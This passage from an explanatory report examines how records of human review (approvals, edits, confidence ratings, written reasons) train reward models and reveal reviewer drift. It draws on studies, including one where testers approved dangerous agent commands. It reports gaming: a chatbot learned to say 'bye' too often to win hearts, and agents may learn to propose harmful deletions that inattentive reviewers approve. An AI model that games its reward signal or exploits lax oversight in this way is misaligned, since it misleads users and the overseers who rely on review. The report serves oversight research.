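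The share of ratings at 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%, but exact agreement with two experts barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. The residents did improve at identifying cases the experts considered suspicious enough for category 4 or 5, from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reviewed the images a second time without the AI, so some of the extra confidence may come from seeing them again.

In 325 readings, residents changed only their confidence. They had to choose a reason from a menu, and in 83% of these readings they chose trust in the AI over their initial judgement. The only other options were that the AI had highlighted an overlooked finding and "other/unclear", so a resident who felt surer because the AI agreed with her had no accurate option. This may be another case where a menu distorted the recorded reasons, here by making residents look more deferential than they were.

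*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma detection, suggests that such reassurance is common. Many of the clinicians interviewed saw AI as a "validator" for decisions they had already made.

An AI can reassure people when it is wrong. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* tested the kind of decisions people make in organisations. When the AI's advice was correct, participants got 52.6% of the answers right and their confidence averaged 63.2%. When the AI was wrong but sounded confident, they got 40.4% right, with almost the same average confidence, 62.8%. The scenarios differed between the two conditions, so the AI's advice may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. Even so, an auditor could not have identified the harder cases from the participants' confidence ratings.

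Experts can also be confidently wrong when working without AI. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, two ophthalmologists judged photographs of premature babies' eyes. Of 18 images from eyes with a serious abnormality of the blood vessels, one doctor called 14 healthy and the other called 17 healthy. Their average confidence in those wrong answers was 4.14 and 4.59 out of 5, respectively. They saw only single images, whereas the reference labels came from full examinations, so some signs may not have been visible. But a hospital that rechecked only its doctors' low-confidence decisions would have missed most of these errors, so ratings can't replace a random second review.

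### How many points are enough?

A scale with 100 points may be no better than one with five. In *Effects of the continuous and discrete confidence rating scales*, Hadjiiski, Chan and colleagues (2005) grouped ten readers' ratings of breast masses, made on a scale from 1 to 100, into 20, 10 and 5 categories. The average AUC stayed between 0.785 and 0.788. They grouped the ratings afterwards, however, and people who see only five options might use them differently.

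A three-point scale can be enough for finding doubtful cases. In the shop's example, merging ratings 1 and 2 into "harmless" and 4 and 5 into "harmful", with 3 as "unsure", gives an AUC of 0.78. Approve-or-reject gives 0.73 and the full five points give 0.81, so the three-point scale provides about two thirds of the improvement.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026), 480 people labelled images of digits by answering "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers avoided percentages because earlier work had found that people are poor at estimating them. The third option picked up real difficulty. On average, 14% of the people who saw an ordinary handwritten digit chose "Unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for computer-generated images designed to be ambiguous. The study did not test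 percentages on the same images, so it can't show which method works better.

A scale with fewer points also makes it easier to calibrate each reviewer. With 300 checked decisions, the shop would average 100 per point on a three-point scale, but only about three per value on a scale from 0 to 100.

If the shop keeps its approve and reject buttons and adds the ratings "sure", "fairly sure" and "unsure", the two answers combine into a six-point scale from sure approval to sure rejection. This is probably the best choice for most approval screens, because the reviewer needs only one extra click and the auditor gets up to five points on the ROC curve.

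A three-point confidence scale is too coarse when a small chance of harm matters. In BI-RADS, the threshold between a follow-up and a possible biopsy is a 2% chance of cancer, and a reviewer who approves a command that could delete a customer database should worry about a 2% risk too. She might honestly answer "sure" whether she thinks the risk is 0.1% or 2%. For such commands, the form would need finer steps at the low end, such as "under 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%" and "over 1%", though few reviewers will have seen enough disasters to tell these apart reliably.

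## What can a reward model learn from each kind of record?

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. Developers then train another model to produce answers that score highly.

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

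P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 62% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. When the person picks A, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

The gradient, or slope, of the loss with respect to r_A is σ(r_A − r_B) − 1. It is negative, so training raises r_A, and its magnitude is greatest when the model had scored B far above A.

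In a Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two scores matters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cautions against reading a score in isolation. Its best model's scores on one test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore predict which of two commands the shop's reviewers would prefer, but not whether either is safe to run.

Oversight records seldom contain such comparisons, because a reviewer usually sees one proposal at a time. They offer other material:

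| Form of record | What a reward model can take from it |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject | One labelled example, usually a positive one |
| Edit | A pair, with the released version above the proposal |
| Escalate or defer | Nothing until someone decides the case |
| Coded reason | A label for one quality, such as the date range |
| Free-text reason | A critique that a model can learn to write before it scores |
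| Confidence rating | A softer label |

### A judgement the reviewer half doubted

Suppose the shop's agent offers two versions of the clean-up command. The reviewer prefers version A but is only 70% sure, and the reward model already scores A higher by 0.5. If the log records only her choice, the loss is 0.474 and the gradient is −0.378.

If the log also holds her confidence, training can use a "soft label" p of 0.7 instead of 1:

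L = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is now 0.624 and the gradient, σ(r_A − r_B) − p, is −0.078. The hard label's gradient is almost five times as large, even though the reviewer was unsure of the judgement. Training on the hard label would also keep increasing A's lead however large it got, while training on the soft label stops at a lead of 0.85, where the model predicts 70%. No prediction can bring the loss for a 70% label below 0.611, so the soft label's higher loss doesn't mean a worse fit.

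Hard labels would work just as well if enough people reviewed each case. If seven of ten reviewers pick A and three pick B, the gradients from their ten hard labels average to the same −0.078. But oversight records usually hold one review per case, so the doubt is lost unless the reviewer records it.

A reviewer can also state how much better A is, which is a different matter. She may be certain that running the deletion at night is slightly better. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Meta then tried subtracting a margin m of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the lead:

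L = −log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

The chosen answer now has to win by about m before the push fades. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, later multiplied the whole loss by the strength of the preference instead. With a lead of 0.5, the options compare as follows:

| Treatment | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.474 | −0.378 |
| Soft label of 70% | 0.624 | −0.078 |
| Margin of 1 ("slightly better") | 0.974 | −0.622 |
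| Margin of 3 ("significantly better") | 2.579 | −0.924 |
| Loss multiplied by 3 | 1.422 | −1.133 |

A margin can only increase how hard training pushes the two responses' scores apart. Llama 2's lowest level, which mixed tiny preferences with unsure ones, had a margin of 0, so those comparisons still counted as full hard labels. If the shop wants training to reflect its reviewers' doubts, it needs soft labels.

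### Does recording the strength help?

Developers have often collected graded ratings and then trained on coarser versions of them. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) describes several well-known projects that reduced the ratings to two or three values before training.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference data allow a fair test because every method can use the same 6,766 pairs. Three to five people compared each pair of answers, rated their preference from "slightly better" to "much better" and explained it in writing. Wang and colleagues then scored the resulting models on RewardBench, 2,985 tasks in which the model picks the better of two answers. The plain Bradley–Terry loss and the margin version both scored 91.5%, and the multiplied version scored 92.7%. Using preference strength helped a little, but only in the multiplied version. Annotators agreed only moderately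 on their ratings before the researchers removed outliers (κ = 0.489), which limits how much any formula could gain.

In all these methods the developer has to guess how far apart "slightly better" and "much better" should be. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let training find the boundaries between the levels. They compared the methods on two NVIDIA datasets with three base models, which makes six combinations:

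| Method | Average RewardBench score | Combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 0 |
| Multiplied loss | 76.8% | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 1 |
| Learned boundaries | 78.5% | 3 |

Learned boundaries did best on average, but did best in only half the combinations. In one of those, they reduced errors from 433 with the plain loss to 282. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the remaining errors were smaller, with the wrong answer scoring 0.5 higher on average instead of 3.8. That comparison is weaker, because multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would make its errors ten times larger without changing any rankings.

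The poor result for soft labels is weak evidence about confidence ratings, because nobody asked the annotators how sure they were. The developers instead assigned a confidence level to each strength rating, for instance by treating "much better" as 95% sure.

### What a one-click reaction teaches

An approval is a single labelled example, so the reward model estimates σ(r), the chance that a person would approve one output. If reviewers approve 97% of commands, a model that predicts 97% for every command will look accurate without learning anything about commands.

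Meta had the opposite imbalance. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to a response, but do so only about 0.1% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million responses, after raising the share with hearts to 10%. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score predicted the rate of hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95.

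The researchers then trained the chatbot to score highly. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16% and it began to say goodbye too often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the chatbot repeatedly said it to a user who was typing gibberish. People tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. Since a heart records only that a user liked something, the reward model learned to score farewells highly.

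*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chatbots that the public uses, reports similar trouble with thumbs-up ratings. Users left clarifying questions unrated and rated the final answer, so the reward models came to favour long answers over questions. The share of positive ratings also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the models could score well by identifying the type of use instead of judging the response. The team eventually used these models only as one signal for ranking candidate responses.

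The shop could run into the same problem. If its reviewers approve nearly every command that reads data and reject many that delete it, the reward model may learn only to recognise deletions. An agent trained on its scores would then avoid deletions the shop needs.

Pairs reduce this problem because both versions address the same request. A log can supply pairs without extra work if it keeps a rejected command with the corrected version the reviewer later approved.

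### Three lessons in one edit

An edit supplies a pair of versions to compare. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the final version can also serve as an example answer to imitate, and the amount of editing as a quantity to reduce.

They tested the first two uses on summaries and emails, with language models playing the users. A thorough editor applied every one of its preferences to each draft, while a partial editor applied only some. The researchers trained the writing model directly, without a separate reward model, using a method that builds the Bradley–Terry formula into the writing model itself. The figures show how much editing a thorough user still had to do afterwards, relative to the length of the text:

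| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the final version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the final version to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Training a model to imitate edited summaries barely helped when the editor had fixed only some of the problems, because the model also copied the ones that remained. Learning from a preference between the draft and the final version requires only that the final version be better. Neither method was best in every case, and on emails that the editor had only partly fixed, even combining the two did worse than using preferences alone.

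Reviewers often fix only some of a draft's problems. If a doctor improves the greeting but overlooks a missed emergency, training a model to imitate the edited draft teaches it to miss emergencies. When the edited draft is instead compared with the original, the mistake has little effect because both versions contain it.

The third use treats edit distance as a penalty, so adding a polite opening line can count for more than correcting a dose. In a plain Bradley–Terry pair, the two edits count equally, which is still wrong. If the record included a severity rating for each correction, developers could multiply the loss by that rating, as NVIDIA did with preference strength.

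NVIDIA has also collected edits on purpose, for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 7,000 people wrote feedback on 81,642 AI responses and edited 14,461 of them. One group wrote the feedback, and another was supposed to follow it when editing. At first many editors followed their own opinions instead, and their versions were on average 122 characters shorter than the originals, probably because deleting is easier than writing.

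A model trained to imitate good edits often returned the original text unchanged, because an edit keeps most of the words and copying everything gets those right. The team responded with 3,274 further comparisons in which a good edit had to beat either a bad edit or no edit. A company that trains on its own logs should expect the same copying, since many drafts go out nearly unchanged.

### Separate scores for separate faults

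A reward model trained on coded reasons can predict several qualities instead of one. The HelpSteer2 data contain ratings of each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model that learned all five scored 92.4% on RewardBench, while one that learned only helpfulness scored slightly higher, at 93.0%. The extra labels didn't make the model better at choosing between answers, but a developer can use them to see why an answer scored badly.

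Menus of reasons produce much less complete data. NVIDIA's annotators rated every answer on every quality, while a reviewer who rejects a command picks only one code. A command marked "wrong date range" may also use the wrong table, and approved commands have no codes. If training treats each missing code as proof that the fault is absent, the model will learn from many false labels, in addition to any codes that reviewers picked carelessly.

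### Writing a critique before the verdict

Generative reward models write a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. Reviewers' written reasons seem well suited to training them, though in the first public test a model trained on such reasons did slightly worse than one trained without them. In 2024, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model to write annotators' justifications before its verdict, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. The same kind of model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0%.

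There is still a good argument for using the reasons. When a model has only two possible verdicts, it can easily be right by luck or for a bad reason, and training rewards it anyway. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that several leading models gave flawed critiques for 20% to 30% of their correct verdicts.

Training on verdicts alone can make a reward model's reasoning worse. In *R-Align* (2026), it raised one model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts that rested on wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In *RightDiff* (2026), accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, while the share of people's stated reasons covered by the model's critiques fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. A company that checked only accuracy would have seen a small improvement in both cases.

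Wang and colleagues at Alibaba therefore gave their model a bonus when its main arguments matched those of a human critique, but only if its verdict was also right. The model averaged 64.8% over seven tests, against 61.6% without the bonus. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also reports consistent gains from rewarding agreement with people's reasons, with the rest of the training unchanged.

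The method can fail when only some records contain a reason, as in most oversight logs. When the Alibaba team gave the bonus on the critiqued examples and trained on verdicts alone for the rest, the result was worse than ignoring the critiques. They had to train another model to estimate the bonus for examples without a critique.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, make fuller use of each critique. A helper model learns from human critiques to write a checklist of points that a good comparison should cover. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and computes

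score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique that matches two points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. The method was tested against others on 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 had human critiques:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitate the critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
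| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdicts plus Alibaba's bonus | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Verdicts plus checklists | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The Alibaba method gained three points in its developers' own tests, but here it gained 0.3 on one model and lost 0.2 on the other. The checklists may do no better when another team tests them. Still, performance improved as Li and colleagues raised the number of critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping the labels fixed, so the critiques seem to help.

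### Substance or style?

A model could also learn to write like a reviewer without learning to judge responses as a reviewer would. Training it to imitate critiques makes this more likely, because the training rewards matching every word, including stock phrases. NVIDIA told the HelpSteer3 annotators to begin with a set sentence about how helpful the response was.

The Alibaba model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the model trained on verdicts alone. It wrote "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. That could be sharper judgement or just a harsher tone. Comparing its critiques with human ones doesn't show which, because the training rewarded resemblance to human critiques.

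A better test is whether the critiques help other models improve answers. Li and colleagues gave them to two other language models, which used them to revise answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. Critiques from the checklist method led to larger improvements than those from the other methods. Tone alone probably doesn't explain this difference, since it would hardly help a model fix a program.

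These results come from much more detailed reasons than oversight logs usually contain. NVIDIA asked for 50 to 250 words and received 438 characters on average, while clinicians who had to justify a prescription typed about 29 characters. A reason like "benefits outweigh risk" would yield very few checklist items. People can also write fluent reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, and training would reward a model for reproducing those too.

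### What else the time could buy

None of these experiments holds labelling time fixed. They compare methods on the same number of pairs, even though writing a critique takes longer than clicking a preference. If judging a pair takes two minutes and explaining the judgement takes two more, the 12,000 critiques in the last experiment would take as long as 12,000 extra labels, which would enlarge the dataset by a fifth. It seems unlikely that those extra labels would have added three points, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

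Deciding whether to collect strength ratings is easier, because a graded choice takes barely longer than a plain one. Even a one-point gain is probably worth the extra time.

Comparisons between forms of feedback also depend on how many mistakes reviewers make with each form. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) simulated ratings, preferences, corrections and descriptions from the same underlying scores and added random noise of varying strength to all four. This makes the forms comparable, but only for random mistakes.

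Reward models cope surprisingly well with some rating errors. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their ratings with random ones, the model performed as well as it did with clean data, and it still learned something useful when they replaced half. Shifting every rating by one step, as a reviewer who is always a little too harsh might, also made almost no difference, because the learned boundaries shifted too.

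### Why unread approvals are worse than random mistakes

Someone who approves without reading makes mistakes in only one direction. She never rejects a harmless command, but labels every harmful one as good.

Take the inattentive team from earlier, which reviewed 800 harmless and 200 harmful commands and approved 170 of the harmful ones. Compare its log with one in which a careful team's labels contain the same number of mistakes, 170, spread at random:

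| | Inattentive team | Random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless commands labelled good | 100% | 83% |
| Harmful commands labelled good | 85% | 17% |
| Difference | 15 points | 66 points |

Both logs have 17% wrong labels. But the inattentive team's log has almost six harmful commands labeled good for every one labeled bad, so a reward model can learn far less from it.

If the reviewer is equally careless about every command, she still approves harmless commands more often than harmful ones, and the difference will show up in a large enough log. That changes if she reads less when she is tired. Suppose she rejects 60% of the harmful commands she reads and 6% of the harmless ones, as in Yan's study. In the morning she reads everything, so she approves 94% of harmless commands. By evening she reads one request in 20 and approves the rest unread, so she approves 97% of harmful commands, a higher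 rate than for harmless ones in the morning.

If the agent proposes routine updates in the morning and risky deletions in the evening, when reviewers are more lenient, the deletions get the higher approval rate. A reward model trained on these records can learn to rank deletions above updates even without timestamps, because the text shows which proposals are deletions. More data of this kind would only reinforce the wrong ranking, and an agent trained on the model's scores would learn to propose such deletions more often.

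Developers can correct for this if they know how often the reviewer errs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a correction that can be written with the catch rate h and the false-alarm rate f. With y as 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, the corrected label is

y′ = (y − 1 + h) / (h − f)

For the inattentive team, h is 0.15 and f is 0. An approval keeps its value of 1, while a rejection becomes −5.67. The 170 approvals and 30 rejections of the 200 harmful commands then add up to zero, as 200 correct labels of 0 would. If h equals f, as it does for someone who never reads the commands, the formula divides by zero, and no correction is possible because she made no judgement to recover.

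The difficulty is that h and f vary from case to case and developers generally can't work them out from the flawed labels alone. Pan and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of their data with correct labels and used it to estimate the error rates for every other case. They measured the results by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse:

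| Correction | General helpfulness data | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.187 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all cases | 0.100 | 0.689 |
| Separate error rates for each case | 0.343 | 0.803 |

Without a correction, the model trained on the helpfulness data did worse than a constant guess. The correction also improved chatbots trained with the reward model. On one test of resistance to harmful requests, a chatbot's safety score rose from 0.665 to 0.794. The researchers added the errors artificially, so real reviewers' mistakes may be harder to estimate.

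The shop could get its correctly labelled cases from the random second review it needs anyway to check its approvals. It should also exclude from its training data any actions that ran under a standing approval and any approvals given within a second of the request. It would lose mostly examples of harmless commands, which it has plenty of.

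## Can the record show that reviewers have drifted?

To correct training data for a reviewer's mistakes, the online shop has to know how often she makes them, and that rate can change. If the shop measures her error rates in January and she reads less carefully by June, the correction will be wrong for the June data.

Reviewer drift can take three forms:

- **Attention:** she reads fewer requests, or reads them less closely.
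- **Threshold:** she reads as carefully as before and has the same idea of harm, but now needs stronger or weaker signs of it before she rejects.
- **Standard:** she has a different view of what counts as harmful. For example, she used to reject any deletion without a backup and now thinks this is fine for old carts.

Her decisions can also change because the agent's proposals have changed, in which case she hasn't drifted at all. Suppose 10% of commands are harmful and she starts with roughly the same error rates as the participants in Yan's study:

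| What happens | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Rejections per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 6% | 114 |
| She approves half the requests unread | 30% | 3% | 57 |
| She needs stronger signs of harm | 47% | 3% | 74 |
| The agent improves, so only 2.6% of commands are harmful | 60% | 6% | 74 |

The log shows 74 rejections whether the reviewer has become more lenient or the agent has improved, so a reader can't tell from the log which happened. A reader can tell from the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate. Those rates also show whether her attention has fallen, which lowers her d′ (skill) from 1.8 to 1.4, or her threshold has moved, which leaves d′ at 1.8.

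The table leaves out a changed standard because the effect of the change depends on which commands she now judges differently. It would probably show up as new mistakes on one kind of command, such as deletions without a backup, while her other decisions stay the same. If the shop has changed its backup policy, the apparent mistakes may be correct decisions.

### When harmful proposals become rare

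Reviewers can drift because the agent they review has improved. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had 84 students act as an ethics board. Each student read 240 short research proposals and pressed "approve" or "reject". At first, a third of the proposals were unethical, according to ratings the researchers had collected from other people. For half the students, that share later fell to about 4%. These students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had accepted earlier, such as giving people a plant that causes itching as a remedy for itching. Students who kept seeing the original mix did not change.

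The same thing happened with coloured dots. As blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue. They did so even when the researchers told them that blue dots would become less common, or asked them to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar but small effect in judgements of psychiatric symptoms.

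If the shop's reviewers behave like this, they will reject more borderline commands as the agent improves. The rejection rate will then fall by less than the improvement justifies, and a manager may conclude that the agent has hardly improved.

But people can also drift the other way. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged coloured dots with or without being told after each one whether they were right. When blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more dots blue, and people with feedback called fewer dots blue. In both cases the threshold moved while d′ stayed about the same. To calculate d′, the researchers had to decide where blue begins. In an earlier study, Levari and colleagues had not calculated it because they saw no objectively correct answer to whether a dot is blue or a proposal acceptable.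 Without an agreed answer, it is hard to tell a moved threshold from a changed standard.

When people search for something, they usually become more reluctant to report it as it becomes rarer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the threshold for reporting rose by a large amount, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Feedback after each case made the shift larger. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

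Reviewers at work rarely get such feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of professional ID checkers, points out that nobody would need a checker if the right answer were already known. Finding a wrong date in a long command is like a search task, while deciding whether a deletion is acceptable is like the ethics task. Expertise may matter too. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices became more willing. The shop therefore can't predict which way its reviewers will drift and has to measure it.

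### One dangerous command

The most direct evidence on people who approve an AI agent's actions comes from a controlled study that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous.

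Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), at a rate that did not change with session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that it allowed.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The fall fits what Anthropic earlier called "approval fatigue", but testers may also have come to trust the agent and raised their threshold for rejecting a command. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often testers rejected harmless commands at each stage.

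The setting was also artificial. A developer might look harder at a command that could destroy her own project, but she might also be less careful when nobody is evaluating her. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default and sells agents that work for long periods without interruption. Still, 86% of testers approved clearly dangerous commands, so real developers could do several times better and still miss many.

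### Why an ordinary log would miss this

Suppose the shop's reviewers show the same fall in catch rate, from 17% to 5%. If 1% of prompts are harmful and reviewers initially reject 3% of all prompts, harmful prompts account for 0.17 percentage points of that 3% and false alarms for the other 2.83. If false alarms stay constant, the rejection rate after the fall is 0.05 + 2.83 = 2.88%.

To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, the shop needs roughly this many cases in each of the two periods it compares:

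n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing a change when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the shop an 80% chance of noticing a real one.

| | All prompts in the log | Planted harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share rejected before | 3.00% | 17% |
| Share rejected after | 2.88% | 5% |
| Difference | 0.12 points | 12 points |
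| Cases needed per period | about 310,000 | about 106 |

About 3,100 of the 310,000 prompts in the second period would be harmful, and reviewers would approve more than 2,900 of them before the shop had enough data to notice the fall in the rejection rate. Even with that much data, the shop would see no fall if reviewers also rejected 12 more harmless prompts in every 10,000, because the rejection rate would stay at 3.00%.

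Both numbers hold only if the cases are independent. The shop would need more cases in practice because one reviewer's decisions tend to resemble each other, but planted cases would still have a very large advantage.

### Warning signs in other records

Richer records offer more signs of drift, but each has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible drift | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| More rejections have the first code on the menu | She clicks whatever is nearest | The agent now makes that mistake more often |
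| Typed reasons become shorter or identical | She no longer thinks about each case | She has found a good wording for a recurring fault |
| Edits shrink | She lets more errors through | The drafts have improved |
| Escalations fall | She overlooks doubtful cases | She has learned to handle them, or nobody answered her earlier ones |
| Confidence ratings bunch at one value | She rates without thinking | The cases have become more alike |

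The shop can easily test some of these explanations. If it shuffles the order of the options and reviewers still favour the top position, they are probably not reading them. Bunched ratings matter less if harmful commands still get the worst ratings, and the shop can check this in its random second reviews. For escalations, it can use a ratio like the one cytology laboratories monitor, which partly corrects for changes in the mix of cases.

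Comparing reviewers also helps. If everyone's edits shrink in the week the shop installs a new version of the agent, the drafts have probably improved. If only one reviewer's edits shrink and the software assigns cases at random, her reviewing has probably changed. The record therefore needs the agent's version and the date of every change to the form, since new categories can make earlier and later data hard to compare, as they did in the EU's moderation database.

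Reviewers can drift without showing these signs. A doctor who stops checking doses may keep rewriting greetings, so the total amount of editing could stay the same.

### Showing reviewers the same cases again

Besides harmful commands, the shop should plant harmless ones, including some that look alarming, to measure the false-alarm rate. The difficulty of each set needs to stay about the same from one period to the next. An obviously dangerous command doesn't test whether reviewers would notice a cut-off date that is wrong by five days.

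A repeat review can test for drift without a known right answer. The shop shows the reviewer a command she judged months ago, hides her earlier decision, and compares it with her new one. Since the command is the same, a different decision can't be due to improvements in the agent.

People are inconsistent even when they haven't drifted, so the direction of the changes matters. If the shop draws old commands at random and she hasn't drifted, she should switch from approving to rejecting about as often as the reverse. Suppose she reviews 500 old commands again and switches 12 from "reject" to "approve" and two from "approve" to "reject". A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so she has probably become more lenient.

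The shop still wouldn't know whether she was right the first time or the second. It could ask her to explain the 12 switches. If she gives the same new principle for most of them, her standard has probably changed. If she looks at them again and says she should have rejected them, she probably wasn't paying attention. Her explanations may be unreliable, as the experiments on choice blindness suggest, so the shop should look for a pattern across many cases. She may also remember some commands, and others may have become more or less risky since she first saw them.

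### What radiologists learned from scoring each other

Radiology spent about twenty years trying to measure its readers through routine second reviews. The best-known programme is the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER*. When a radiologist reads a new scan and finds earlier images of the same area, she can score her colleague's earlier report. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* lists the current scores:

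| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reports agree |
| 2a | A discrepancy, unlikely to matter clinically |
| 2b | A discrepancy, likely to matter clinically |
| 3a | The radiologist should have detected it, but it did not matter clinically |
| 3b | The radiologist should have detected it, and it mattered clinically |

The scorer can also code the cause of a discrepancy as interpretation, perception or communication, according to the American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*.

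O’Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, tested an older version of the scale at a Canadian practice, where reviewers fully agreed with 99.1% of 1,705 earlier reports. Only 0.6% of the reports contained a clinically significant discrepancy. In six other published data sets, full agreement ranged from 95.6% to 97.1%.

There are several reasons to doubt these figures. Reviewers skipped 24% of the cases the software assigned to them, and one skipped 74%. O’Keeffe and colleagues suspect that their reviewers scored some minor disagreements as agreement. They cite a study in which some reports with a score of 1 also had critical written comments, and an institution where individual radiologists gave a score of 2 to between 0% and 7.3% of cases. If a strict scorer replaced a lenient one there, everyone's results would seem to get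 worse.

Senior doctors who re-read scans first read by trainees find far more discrepancies than colleagues who review each other's work. They found discrepancies in 14% of 1,250 CT reports in *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* and 14.5% of 993 scans in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*. This doesn't prove that colleagues are too lenient with each other, because trainees make more mistakes and these scans were harder than average.

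*Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012) is stronger evidence against the scores. Twenty-one radiologists scored 25 cases from a hospital's database of discrepancies, with a description of each discrepancy in front of them. In 20 cases, they disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (κ = 0.11).

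Even with perfect scorers, the programme would detect drift slowly. If a radiologist's rate of significant discrepancies doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%, a practice would need about 3,900 scored reports from before the change and another 3,900 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 scored reports a month, each set would take more than three years to collect. Scoring is also time-consuming. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* estimates that re-reading 5% of just five types of examination would take a skilled radiologist more than 60 hours a year.

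### Why agreement can mislead

The 99.1% and the 0.11 are less contradictory than they look, because two scorers who each gave a 1 to a random 97% of reports, without reading any, would agree about 94% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier for sorting comments, subtracts this chance agreement. For two reviewers who approve shares a₁ and a₂ of all cases, it is

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

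Unfortunately, this correction makes kappa sensitive to the mix of cases. Suppose two of the shop's reviewers work independently, and each catches 90% of harmful commands and rejects 2% of harmless ones. Neither ever changes, but the agent improves:

| | Half of commands harmful | 2% of commands harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Share each reviewer approves | 54% | 96.2% |
| Observed agreement | 89.0% | 95.8% |
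| Chance agreement | 50.3% | 92.8% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.42 |

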